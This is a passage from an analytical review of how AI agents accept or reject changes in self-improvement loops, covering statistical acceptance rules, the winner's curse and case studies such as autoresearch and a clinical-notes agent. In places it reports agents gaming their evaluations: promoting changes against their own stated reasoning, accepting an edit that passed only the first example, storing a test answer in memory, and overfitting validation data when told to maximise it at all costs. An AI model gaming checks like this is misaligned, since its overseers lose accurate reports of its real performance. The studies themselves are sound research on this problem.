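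A model that ignored bad results could start giving up too early when allowed to reason for longer. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode answered from memory on 97% of the questions with a broken tool, compared with 11% without reasoning. But where the tool recovered after two bad results, it answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided agent that partly followed the evidence, and it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the five-result rule would have stopped it.

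Zhang and colleagues studied searches, not decisions to promote a change, but their finding is a warning for anyone who checks an agent's restraint by reading its explanations. An agent could write that a gain of 4 points is within the noise and promote the candidate anyway.

### From early bandit tests to newer models

Researchers noticed this gap earlier in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons to choose from (*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*). One button paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times and then never returned to it, so an unlucky start was enough to rule that button out permanently.

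The only setup that explored well combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a table of each button's average, calculated by other software. A similar summary did little for the models in Wellocate, probably because their difficulty was finding new candidates, whereas a bandit problem supplies the full list of options.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) described the same early commitment as greediness and found a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model fails to act on what it knows. Training the models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning made them explore more and narrowed the gap. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that models are useful for suggesting what to try when the options have meaning. Code and wording have meaning, unlike the scrambled letters in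 Wellocate, so an agent that proposes changes to them may run out of ideas less often than the models tested there.

Agents still commit early in recent tests. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two partners for 50 rounds. They often settled on one within the first few rounds and kept it to the end, even when the other was better. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports a similar pattern in search tasks, where models did worse than simple rules that explore first and then use the best option found.

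Newer models have improved more at interpreting evidence than at collecting it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested the two skills separately with a game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player has to identify the 90% button after 2 to 15 presses. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions from their presses at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, and the loss from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0.

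Agents can also abandon a correct option. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 models designed drones and could test up to 200 of them in at most ten batches before submitting a final design. The best model's drones survived 68% of the time, while the best possible designs survived 78% to 85%. The models tried too few designs and tended to move away from correct ones they had already found. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to weak causal reasoning, but noise may have contributed. In a batch of 20 drones, a survival rate of about 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so one unlucky batch can make a good design look bad.

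### How general is the problem?

Agents often overreact to noise in these tests, but the same model can do so at very different rates. GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claims in 110 samples when Liu told it to use a 5% significance level, made them in 16% to 20% of samples when no level was set, and reported a finding in 88% of trials when the prompt asked for one. The tasks also differed, so the instructions do not explain the whole range, but an error rate measured under one instruction is weak evidence of the same model's error rate under another. In Gunsilius and colleagues' tests on data from a well-known study of minimum wages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time, while Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable.

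Agents that check too much are rarely misled by a lucky reading, but they may find little worth promoting, which can look like restraint to an observer.

Some errors come from poor statistics. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled every column of real datasets to destroy any relationship between them, then asked OpenAI's Codex agent whether one existed. It sometimes confidently said yes, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it had tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Its estimates of how often a repeated analysis would give a stronger answer were almost useless on shuffled data. Better statistical knowledge would help with such mistakes, but it would probably help less when an agent judges the evidence correctly and then acts against that judgment.

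Most of these experiments used simple agents, which limits how far the results apply. The models in Wellocate had no tools and no plan that carried over between rounds, and three of the five were older models. Many of the agents with broken search tools ran on small models. An agent that calculates standard errors in code and keeps careful records might do better. Simulated data can also be easier or harder than real data in ways that favour one method, as Liu's single straight-line predictor did. Most of these tests end once the agent reports a false finding, so they don't show how much damage it does when an agent bases later proposals on it.

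## Self-improvement loops run under different acceptance rules

Researchers can measure the damage from overreacting to noisy scores by running a whole self-improvement loop several times, with the same model proposing changes but a different acceptance rule each time. They then score the accepted versions on an audit set of tasks that neither the agent nor the rule has seen. Even with the same model, the candidates differ between runs because the model builds on the versions each rule has accepted.

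### Loops with little to gain

Greedy acceptance does worst when scores are noisy and no large improvement is available. ZayxShawn had three small Qwen2.5 models solve grade-school maths problems under an editable system prompt. Another model suggested one edit per round, and the loop scored the prompt with and without the edit on the same 40 problems every time. Random word choice made an unchanged prompt's score vary from round to round.

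| Model size (parameters) | Greedy changes per run | Share false | Final change in accuracy, greedy | Final change in accuracy, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | −1 point |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A change counts as false here if it did not raise accuracy on 120 audit problems. PACE, which promotes a candidate only when a betting test reaches its threshold, made two changes in nine runs, both false. The losses under greedy acceptance are averages over only three runs per model, and the 3-point loss is smaller than the spread between runs.

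The largest model's audit score ended where it began, although all of its roughly 40 greedy changes counted as false. If none of them raised the score, nearly all must have left it exactly unchanged, so they used computing time but did no harm.

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) estimates how much peeking adds to the problem. An agent repeatedly retrains a policy, the model that controls a robot arm, and tests it on simulated tasks such as putting a book in a caddy. One unchanged policy, scored twelve times on 100 attempts each, averaged 56.5% with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Yu used these measurements to simulate comparisons between two equally good policies, checking the results after every 100 attempts up to 1,200. An ordinary paired test that stopped at the first significant result wrongly promoted the new policy in 16% of simulations. Two anytime-valid tests did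 so in less than 1%, and still detected a true gain of 8 points in 61% and 86% of simulations.

This protection depended on testing both policies under the same conditions. When Yu simulated noise that affected each policy separately, the betting test and the other rules that count individual attempts made false promotions between 12% and about 50% of the time.

### Repairing a planted weakness

The rules look more alike when the agent has something obvious to fix. In another trial, ZayxShawn added a harmful instruction to the starting prompt. PACE made only one change per run, which removed the instruction. Greedy acceptance also removed it but made about two more changes, and 30% to 42% of its changes were false.

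With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, because a harmful change caused a large loss in some greedy runs. The greedy results had a standard deviation of 30 points over five runs, so the difference could be due to chance. A simple paired test on all 40 problems did as well as PACE, though PACE used fewer evaluations by stopping early. When ZayxShawn weakened the planted instruction so that removing it would add only 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all 18 and PACE gained 14.

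Gao and colleagues also planted weaknesses, in agents that ran on the models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. One starting agent, for example, had instructions to answer every question with the first article title it saw. The tasks were questions about Wikipedia articles, reading comprehension that needs arithmetic, and programming problems. With two models and three kinds of task there were six settings, and each rule had five runs of 30 rounds in each. Every round compared two versions on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. Averaged over the six settings, the results on 300 test tasks were:

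| | Greedy | PACE | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final gain | 23.6 points | 22.4 points | 24.8 points |
| Accepted changes that brought no gain | 45.6% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Improving candidates accepted | 51% | 8% | 14% |
| Largest fall during a run | 5.0 points | 0.01 points | 0.05 points |

TRUST, which limits the share of promotions that lower performance by more than a set tolerance, accepted only one in seven of the improving candidates but gained as much as greedy acceptance, because a few large repairs made up most of the available gain. TRUST finished ahead of PACE in all six settings and ahead of greedy acceptance in four. Greedy acceptance led by 4.8 points on reading comprehension with DeepSeek and by 1.5 points on programming with Qwen. TRUST's average lead over greedy acceptance was 1.2 points, or about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent.

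One of the greedy mistakes shows how a lucky result can hide a large loss. In round 17 of a programming run, the proposing model suggested that the agent stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem. On the 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same, for an average gain of 4 points. On the 300 test problems, the average score fell from 75% to 67%. One test problem asked for the possible number of days off in a Martian year. The new program ignored days left over after whole weeks, so it passed the first example, which had no leftover days, but failed four of the five tests.

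Gao and colleagues also tested greedy acceptance in a loop that used the same 20 questions to propose changes and to judge them. The score on those questions rose by 24 points. On 100 new questions, the gain peaked at 5 points after the first round, and by round ten the agent scored 2 points lower than at the start. One accepted edit stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album in the agent's memory. The agent then got that question right, but a question about a Korean band's debut album brought up the same memory, which changed the selection of articles and left out one the agent needed. After this edit, scores fell on 13 of the new questions and rose on none.

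### Small gains in a long search

Sun and colleagues tested the rules in a much longer search with far more data. In each of 200 rounds, a Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts forest type from map data. They ran each rule 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with one of 10,000. Another 50,000 examples served as the audit set.

| Rule | Final gain, 2,000 examples | False promotions | Final gain, 10,000 examples | False promotions |
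|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 points | 75 of 390 | 7.19 points | 71 of 426 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 points | 4 of 193 | 7.23 points | 3 of 243 |
| Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 candidates | 2.35 points | 0 of 38 | 6.90 points | 0 of 194 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 0 of 97 | 7.19 points | 0 of 177 |

REUSE, under which the agent learns only whether a candidate was promoted, matched greedy acceptance and made no false promotions. However, four runs that gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points substantially raised its average with 2,000 examples. The other 26 REUSE runs averaged 6.5 points, and no run under any other rule gained more than 7.4. The median gain was 6.9 points under REUSE and 7.2 under greedy acceptance. Ten new REUSE runs with the same settings averaged 6.4 points.

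The acceptance rule was also not the only difference in the comparison. Under REUSE, the proposing model worked on a draft using 20,000 separate development examples and submitted it to the evaluation set only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues removed the draft and tested one candidate in every round, REUSE again made no false promotions, but on 2,000 examples it made only one promotion per run instead of 3.2. Part of REUSE's progress therefore came from combining small changes into larger ones that a strict test could detect.

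In a smaller trial, Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of the final test by running the same search ten times with it and ten times without it. They cut the development set to 500 examples so that more bad drafts would get through. With the test, REUSE rejected all nine drafts that were not improvements and promoted 47 that were. Without it, there were six false promotions across five runs, the worst of which lost 0.56 points. The final gains were about the same with and without the test.

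### Why greedy acceptance errs more in some loops

Greedy acceptance promoted 13 candidates per run in Sun and colleagues' search, out of as many as 1,600. It promoted about as many in ZayxShawn's noisy loops, which tested only one candidate per round. The difference in promotion rate probably depends mainly on whether the loop measures the incumbent again, which removes the protection a stored score gives it.

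The forest programs always give the same answers, and each run used one fixed evaluation set, so the incumbent kept its score. The incumbent got a new score each round in ZayxShawn's loops because of random word choice, and in Gao and colleagues' loops because each round used a new sample of tasks. ZayxShawn also reports that greedy acceptance made almost no changes on the same maths problems when the starting prompt was already good, which suggests that random answers caused most of the changes in the noisy trial.

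Yu's robot loop compared new policies with the stored score of the current best, so a lucky score raised the bar for every later candidate. In round 2, a new policy succeeded in 63 of 100 attempts and replaced one with a recorded rate of 55%. The loop ran until round 26, but later changes scored only between 47% and 55%. Repeated scoring eventually put the winner's true rate at 56.5%, so its stored score was 6.5 points too high and the recorded gain of 8 points was mostly luck. Yu calculates that the best of 27 such scores is 9.8 points too high on average.

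### Rules that accept almost nothing

Gao and colleagues also tried two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, which limits the chance of any false promotion in the whole run. One accepted nothing in 30 runs, and the other accepted three changes in total, even though the limit was a generous 50%.

The test they used explains much of this. The version that accepted three changes promotes a candidate only if its average lead on n tasks exceeds

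√[2 × ln(1/α)/n]

where α is the error allowance for that round. The allowance was 12.5% in the first round and 0.4% in the last. With 40 tasks, a candidate needed a lead of 32 points in round 1 and 52 points in round 30. The formula is valid for any scores between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for much more noise than most comparisons contain. On pass-or-fail tasks, an exact sign test with the same allowance would accept three wins and no losses in round 1, a lead of 7.5 points, and eight wins and no losses in round 30, a lead of 20. Whole-run control is strict on 40 tasks, but the choice of test made it much stricter.

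More data also helps. The Bonferroni rule in Sun and colleagues' search accepted nothing in ten of its 30 runs with 2,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, it reached 96% of the greedy gain.

TRUST avoided this problem by tolerating some losses. On the Wikipedia questions with DeepSeek, Gao and colleagues varied the tolerance:

| Tolerated loss | Final gain | Accepted changes that brought no gain |
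|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | none accepted |
| 5 points | 4.9 points | 0% |
| 10 points (default) | 11.6 points | 10% |
| 15 points | 11.6 points | 58% |

TRUST's good results therefore depend on a well-chosen tolerance. If Gao and colleagues chose the default after seeing these test results, its advantage in this setting is probably somewhat overstated.

### What whole-run control adds

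Wu and colleagues tested their Statistical Gödel Machine on problems where they knew the true effect of every change. In one, a loop adjusts a method for calculating integrals, and its score is the share of 36 functions that the method integrates accurately enough. A rule that accepted changes after a quick check on eight samples made at least one false promotion in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Whole-run control made none and ended with a score of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick check, but it used nine times as many evaluations. A separate 5% test for each candidate also made no false promotions and reached 77.7%, with slightly fewer evaluations than whole-run control. When they required more accurate integrals, even the quick check made no false promotions, so the stricter rules only added evaluations.

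A simulation with weaker improvements shows that whole-run control can have drawbacks. The candidates included good, useless and harmful changes, and the best raised the score by 0.10 units.

| | 5% test for each candidate | Whole-run control |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a false promotion | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Improvements accepted per run | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Final gain (units) | 0.121 | 0.031 |

Whole-run control reduced the gain by three quarters, and the errors it prevented were already rare. Nearly all of them were promotions of changes with no effect, and the 5% test promoted a harmful change in only one of 2,000 runs. The betting test was poorly suited to such small effects, so a better one would have recovered some of the gain. In this simulation, though, no test with the same limits on data and error could have detected most of these improvements by the tenth attempt.

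Wu and colleagues also ran a short loop that trained an image classifier. Their rule accepted a change that raised accuracy by 12 points and rejected the next candidate, which had gained 0.4 points on development data. On a separate audit, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent, so rejecting it lost almost no accuracy. Their revised paper no longer counts some promotions from earlier experiments as proven, because the recorded evidence does not meet the rule's standard.

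### How reliable are the labels?

ZayxShawn's and Gao and colleagues' error rates rest on audits of 120 and 300 tasks, which are too few to judge small changes. Suppose two versions get different results on a tenth of the audit tasks, and a researcher calls a promotion false unless the new version scores higher. The chance of that label is:

| True effect of the change | Labelled false with 120 tasks | Labelled false with 300 tasks |
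|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 point | 47% | 36% |
| No effect | 61% | 57% |
| Loss of 1 point | 74% | 77% |

For changes this small, the label is little better than a coin toss. If a greedy loop promotes many slightly useful edits, the audit overstates its error rate. If most of the edits do nothing, the audit makes greedy acceptance look better than it is, because about 40% of these useless edits appear to be gains. An error rate of 45.6% on 300 tasks is consistent with either case.

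The labels are more accurate for the statistical rules, which mostly promoted large repairs that are easy to detect in any audit. Part of the gap in error rates may therefore come from the size of the changes each rule accepts. The largest fall during a run has a similar bias, because noise on the audit set inflates it more when a rule makes more changes.

ZayxShawn's audit also measured a slightly different agent from the one in the loop, because it turned off random word choice. This makes scores steadier, but an edit that changes how often a model solves a hard problem may then leave every audit answer unchanged, and ZayxShawn counts such a tie as false.

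Greedy acceptance and the quick check still made many false promotions in the trials by Sun and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, so the problem is not just an artefact of small audits. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 audit examples, which would give a standard error of only 0.14 points in the table's example. Wu and colleagues calculated the true effects in their integration problem exactly.

Observing no errors does not show that the true error rate is zero. A rule with a 3% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 97 promotions (0.97⁹⁷), so REUSE's result is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. REUSE's guarantee is that at most 5% of runs will contain a false promotion. Thirty runs without one are compatible with a rate of up to 9.5% of runs, so they cannot confirm the guarantee without its proof. PACE made no errors with the planted instruction, but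 it made only five promotions per model, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 45%.

### More reliable, but not always better in the end

The trials give good evidence that statistical rules make a loop more reliable. The rules reduced false promotions across different models, tasks and kinds of change, and some of the setbacks they prevented were serious. In Wu and colleagues' integration problem, every run in which the quick check made a false promotion included a harmful change.

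The trials do not consistently show that these rules produce a better final agent. Many false promotions do little or no damage, and greedy acceptance also promotes far more of the real improvements. In Gao and colleagues' loops, greedy acceptance gained faster at first but then lost some of its progress, and TRUST overtook it only in the later rounds, so a shorter trial could have favoured greedy acceptance.

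In one of Yu's comparisons, the most cautious rule did worst. Yu took eight versions of a robot policy, saved at different points in its training, and used five tasks to choose among them and five others to judge the choice. The final version succeeded in 60% of attempts on the judging tasks. Choosing the version with the highest score on the first five tasks gave 54%, as did a betting test, while requiring a lead of 12 points gave 50%. The 12-point rule made only one false promotion per 1,000 simulated runs.

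More attempts barely helped, because they could only show which version was better on the tested tasks, and the other tasks favoured a different version. The policy had also kept improving throughout training, so choosing the most trained version would have picked the best one without any measurement. Yu expects the result to reverse when a policy gets worse late in training, but the comparison covers only one training run.

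## Agents' improvement loops observed in use

Trials that compare acceptance rules need several copies of the same loop, but most people who use a loop run it once. Reports of these single runs cover larger models, live users and patient records, which the trials do not, though they rarely show what would have happened under a different rule.

### Autoresearch

Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. In it, a coding agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts a validation text, in bits per byte (lower is better). If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous script. This rule is greedy acceptance with a stored score. VentureBeat reports that the agent ran 126 experiments in one night and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

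A second run lasted two days and tried about 700 changes. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy then applied about 20 of them to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. The time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

That 11% is better evidence than the scores from the five-minute runs. The agent chose its changes by those scores, so the winner's curse inflates them. The agent did not use the larger model's training time to choose changes, and 20 edits that scored well only by luck would probably have left that time about the same. But the result supports only the set as a whole, since a few strong changes could produce the full speed-up while the rest do nothing. VentureBeat describes the 20 as the improvements that transferred. If Karpathy dropped others because they failed on the larger model, the 11% also reflects some selection.

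Luck alone is also unlikely to explain how many changes the agent kept. *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces the project's first published chart, which shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. If none of the 83 changes had any effect, a loop with a stored score would keep about four on average, by the earlier calculation. It would keep so few because the stored best score contains luck built up over many rounds, which makes it hard to beat by chance. Each large real improvement replaces that score with one that lacks the built-up luck, so the next worthless edit again has close to an even chance of beating it.

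At least one of the 15 was a false promotion. In a Hacker News discussion posted by simonpure, a reader noticed that the last kept improvement only changed the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed determines which random numbers the training uses, so a new one can't make the method better. Another kept change, which raised the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training, looked more plausible. Neither helped in a later session. Karpathy commented that "These things are fragile," as quoted in adlrocha's *Auto-research*.

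Other people's runs give a rough idea of the noise. In a log from The New Guard, about 60 changes scored within 0.005 bits of the baseline. If ten changes had produced Karpathy's overnight gain of 0.028, they would have averaged less than 0.003 each. According to the log at SundialHub, most of the variation in its scores came from the GPUs. Every run lasts five minutes, so a slower machine completes less training.

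Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, measured the noise in a similar small model after testing his own changes by hand. His best change improved the result by 2%, and another improved it by only 0.3%. In seven further training runs, the random initial weights affected the result quite a lot, while other randomness during training had little effect. Fixing the seed may therefore not be enough, because changing the model's size or structure can change its initial weights even with the same seed.

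### A chatbot's prompt, tested on live users

Slingshot AI runs an improvement loop on Ash, its mental health chatbot, and describes eight cycles of it in *SAGE* (a different method from the sign-test rule of the same name in the first section). In each cycle, agents study recent conversations and write new versions of the chatbot's instructions. Clinicians review these versions, and the company tests one to three of them live against the current version for about 48 hours. It excludes any version that does worse on safety or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It then promotes the version with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day, if that gain is positive. The gain doesn't have to pass a significance test.

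Seven of the eight cycles ended in a promotion. The table shows each measured gain, the estimated chance that the new version was better, and the gain after shrinkage.

| Cycle | Measured gain | Chance of being better | Gain after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 88% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 82% | 1.5% |
| 3 | no promotion | – | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 63% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 98% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 77% | 1.3% |
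| 7 | 3.1% | 92% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 6.5% | 98% | 2.5% |

Multiplying the measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%. The developers recognised that the winner's curse had inflated this figure and estimated a prior from all 19 versions they had tested. In that prior, true effects averaged 1.0% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, while the typical standard error of a measurement was 3.1 points. Shrinkage reduces the total to 13.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 22.7%, and a simulation of the selection process gave 11.1%, so more than half of the apparent improvement was probably luck.

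The corrected figure depends heavily on the prior mean. Shrinkage pulled each gain towards 1.0%, so promoting seven average versions would give a total gain of about 7%. With a prior mean of zero and the same spread, the total would be 7.7%, with an interval of about −1% to 17%. The average of the nineteen results has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, which is too large to tell which mean is right. The published interval leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the prior as known.

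Still, the loop probably gained from acting on weak evidence. A rule that required a 95% chance of being better would have promoted only the versions in cycles 5 and 8, whose shrunken gains total about 5%. This comparison is rough because later versions would have started from different instructions under that rule.

In cycle 4, the company excluded a version designed for brevity because the safety check found that 14% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 3% for the current version. The version's retention result was acceptable, and collecting more retention data would not have revealed the problem.

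### A clinical agent that got worse

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Massachusetts General Hospital of an agent that rewrites its own instructions for finding symptoms in medical notes. The agent starts with only the name of a symptom. In each of seven rounds, it classifies 200 development notes, analyses its errors and revises the instructions. Another 200 notes are used for validation. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases the agent finds (sensitivity) with the share of flagged notes that are true cases.

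| Symptom | Share of notes with it | Validation F1, round 1 | Validation F1, round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Brain fog after Covid | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The agent ended up worse on all three symptoms. For brain fog, its validation sensitivity swung between 100% and zero. In the rounds where it found no cases, it still classified at least 95% of the notes correctly, because so few mentioned the symptom. Cagan and colleagues conclude that rarer symptoms make the loop less stable. That conclusion fits the swings in sensitivity but not the final scores, which fell much more for shortness of breath than for the rarer chest pain.

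The classifying model did not choose words at random, so the swings were real changes in its behaviour. The agent was overcorrecting, like the operator who moves Deming's funnel after every drop. When the model flagged too many notes, the agent tightened the instructions until the model missed true cases, then loosened them again. With only about six brain fog cases in 200 notes, one missed case lowers sensitivity by about 17 percentage points. The agent already had a rule to restore the previous instructions if the development score fell, but the rule did not prevent the decline.

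Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. One, a guiding agent that ordered a new direction whenever the score failed to improve, made overfitting worse. On brain fog, it reached the highest development F1, 0.47, but its validation F1 was zero. Their paper reports that this agent reduced the swings on the development notes, but the research group's summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), says it intensified them.

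The remedy that worked was to let all seven rounds finish and then choose the version with the best development score. For every symptom, that was the version from round 1, so all the later work was discarded. In hindsight, the round 2 version would have scored 0.44 on brain fog instead of 0.25, but with so few cases, the best of seven validation scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

Cagan and colleagues also report that the selected version beat an expert word list by 331% at detecting brain fog. The word list had flagged every note, which gives an F1 of 0.058, so beating it is weak evidence that the agent was useful.

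### How much does reuse harm in practice?

One autoresearch user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found little sign of this when Claude agents improved models on eight datasets over runs of up to several hundred rounds. Scores on the validation data and on separate holdout data rose together.

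Their explanation is that good training methods can be described briefly. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but it ends up using a list of familiar choices, which leaves little room for the quirks of one dataset. To test this, they had a model summarise each successful method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new agent, given only this summary and the training data, came within 5% of the original result or beat it for 38 of 41 methods. In another test, agents that were told only whether each model was a new best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

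Bertran and colleagues could also make the agents overfit by giving them direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. New agents working from short summaries could not reproduce these advantages.

Bertran and colleagues describe studies of human researchers that also found limited overfitting. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues found little substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. However, a 2025 study by Schneider and colleagues found that tuning a model's settings often overfits the validation data, usually mildly but sometimes badly enough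 that the tuned model performs worse than one with default settings.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about agents that revise their own harness (the instructions, tools and control code around a fixed model). They divided tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for testing it. Across three models, the average success rate on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

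Wang and colleagues attribute this to severe overfitting, but the evidence for that is weak. When they improved and tested the harness on the same tasks, success on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose. The test was also small, with only 34 tasks. If two harnesses get different results on a fifth of them, the comparison has a standard error of about 8 points. Averaging the two runs with each of the three models would reduce that only to about 3 points, even if the runs were fully independent. The result is therefore compatible with a modest real gain.

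In a comparison with simpler methods, running the original harness five times on each task and keeping any attempt that passed the tests solved 82% of tasks. Revising the harness over five rounds and counting every task solved at least once gave 79%. Much of the apparent improvement from revision may therefore come from repeated attempts. Revision helped far more in long, unfamiliar games, but the agent adapted its harness to each game separately, so those results do not test whether a harness revised for one game helps in another.

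The size of the evaluation set probably explains much of the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues mostly used between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples, while Wang and colleagues used 45 tasks for the search. For an agent that makes seven improvements in 50 attempts and learns only which ones succeeded, Bertran and colleagues' general error bound is 4.7 points with 5,000 examples and about 50 points with 45. Gao and colleagues' loop, which overfitted the 20 questions it reused, fits this explanation. Autoresearch is closer to Bertran and colleagues' experiments because it also adjusts training methods and scores them on a large amount of text.

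False promotions can be common even when overfitting is mild. If an agent keeps ten useful changes and ten that do nothing, its validation and holdout scores will rise together. Bertran and colleagues' language-model run may be an example. The agent made about 30 non-default choices, yet a 16-token summary, too short to list them all, was enough to reproduce the result.

An agent can also mistake noise for overfitting. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes one that added advice to a prompt for competition mathematics. Training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.2%. The agent recorded a permanent lesson that subject-specific additions hurt, and spent the rest of the run removing material. Distinguishing a 0.9-point drop from chance would take thousands of problems. The agent finally chose a prompt it had not validated, which scored 52.0%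 on 150 test examples, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The paper suggests that the agent's accumulated understanding was a better guide than the scores, but the chosen prompt produced only four more correct answers.

### Missing comparisons and missing failures

None of these accounts shows what the same agent would have achieved under another acceptance rule. A stricter rule might have rejected autoresearch's useless edits, or it might have rejected some of the 20 that helped. Slingshot AI did not keep a group of users on the original instructions, because its policy forbids leaving people on a version the company believes is worse. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, close to the corrected estimate, but the app was changing in other ways too.

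Successes are also more likely to be published. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments in one night, according to Kahn. Someone whose agent found nothing overnight has less reason to post about it, so widely known gains are likely to be larger than typical ones. This is another case of the winner's curse, with selection among users instead of candidates. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists the autoresearch speed-up among "anecdotes about autonomous contributions". It sees more value in public challenges such as the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, where researchers can compare agents' contributions with human progress over time.

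Wide adoption of a change doesn't show that its benefit has been replicated. VentureBeat describes a network of 35 agents that ran autoresearch and shared their successes. One agent found that a different way of setting the initial weights lowered the loss by 21%, and within hours 23 others had adopted the idea. A gain that large is unlikely to be noise, but a small gain due to chance could spread through the network in the same way.

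For autoresearch, at least, the 20 changes could easily be checked directly. Someone could remove each one from the final script in turn, train each resulting version ten times with different seeds, and compare the results with ten runs of the full script. At five minutes a run, this would take about 17.5 hours on one GPU.

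## A decision rule for agents, and when acting on weak evidence is right

An agent that avoids nearly all false promotions can still do badly, because every real improvement it rejects is also a loss. A significance test limits false promotions to 5%, regardless of how much harm a false promotion does or how much is lost by missing an improvement.

Suppose a change takes no effort or expense to make or undo, and a 1-point loss hurts as much as a 1-point gain helps. Suppose also that the agent's ideas have no effect on average, with true effects that typically vary by 2 points, as in the shrinkage example. Every candidate with a positive measured gain then has a positive shrunken estimate, so greedy acceptance is the best rule. On 200 tasks, it gains 0.42 points per candidate on average. A one-sided 5% test, which requires a lead of about 5.3 points, prevents many mistakes but gains only 0.16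 points per candidate, 62% less than greedy acceptance.

*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) recommends that Netflix launch every idea whose shrunken estimate exceeds the cost of implementing it. For one group of Netflix experiments, with 5 million users per test, the best p-value threshold was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In a simulated example, requiring a p-value below 0.05 lost up to nearly 80% of the possible returns.

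They also worked out when the 5% rule would be correct. Implementing an idea would have to cost about nine times the size of the average idea's effect, which they roughly equate to a year's work for several engineers or data scientists. Alternatively, losses would have to count about 60 times as much as gains. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion about Amazon's supply chain. They call the 5% rule "far from optimal" and recommend setting the threshold from data.

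### Many small tests or a few large ones

The same reasoning applies to the size of a test. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) shows that the best size depends on how often ideas have very large effects. Suppose that, for large x, the share of ideas with a true effect above x is proportional to x^(−α). A small α means very large effects are fairly common, which statisticians call a fat tail.

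A small test on n users can reliably detect only effects several standard errors above zero, so the smallest detectable effect is proportional to 1/√n. Adding up the value of all ideas above that level gives a total proportional to n^((α − 1)/2). If a company divides N users equally among I ideas, its total gain is therefore proportional to

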